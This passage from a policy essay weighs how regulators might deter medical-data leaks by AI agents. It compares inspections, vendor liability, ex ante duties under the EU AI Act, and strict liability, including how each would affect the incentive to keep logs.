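Regulators could make the same penalties a stronger deterrent by looking for unsafe agents before they leak data. An inspector can find a login that opens every file at any time of year, whereas serious leaks are rare and may stay hidden. If OCR inspected one clinic in five each year and collected $552,250 from any whose agent had such a login, the expected payment would be about $110,000 a year, enough to make a $100,000 control worth buying. HIPAA already allows OCR to penalise inadequate access limits without a leak, but OCR would need far more inspectors and a clearer statement of what an agent may open.

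Solove and Hartzog would keep much of the existing law but extend it to the companies whose products make breaches likely. For agents, that would mean duties on vendors and model developers even when they never hold a patient's file. This would address the complaint that clinics are held liable for weaknesses they can't fix. But responsibility could be hard to prove, because a leak may result from the model, the vendor's software and the clinic's settings together.

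Others want *ex ante* duties, which apply before any harm occurs. For example, a law could require every agent with access to medical files to keep logs, use a restricted login and get approval before sending files to a new address. Shavell's analysis supports such duties when injurers can't pay or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and both are true of many agent vendors. But it favours liability when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, which is also true here. Agents change every few months, so a detailed rule could soon require the wrong precaution.

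The EU's AI Act shows how such duties can fall short. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterward. But an agent can gain a new tool, or find one, the day after it passes an assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the expertise and money to monitor agents in use. Rules about access and records would probably stay useful longer than rules about models, because it will still matter which files an agent can open and where it sent them.

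Strict liability for the deployer or vendor would close the legal gap between the hospital's clerk and its AI agent, and patients would not need experts to argue about which precautions were reasonable. It would also give companies a reason to consider whether some tasks need an agent at all, because they would have to pay for the harm even a careful agent caused. But some useful agents would disappear, including ones that make fewer mistakes than the people they replace.

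Strict liability would also make the logging problem worse. When liability depends on fault, a careful clinic wants logs because it can use them to prove that it was careful. Under strict liability, the logs could only show that the leak happened, so even a careful clinic would do better financially without them. A strict liability rule for agents would therefore need to come with a duty to keep logs, and a penalty large enough that nobody gains by deleting them.
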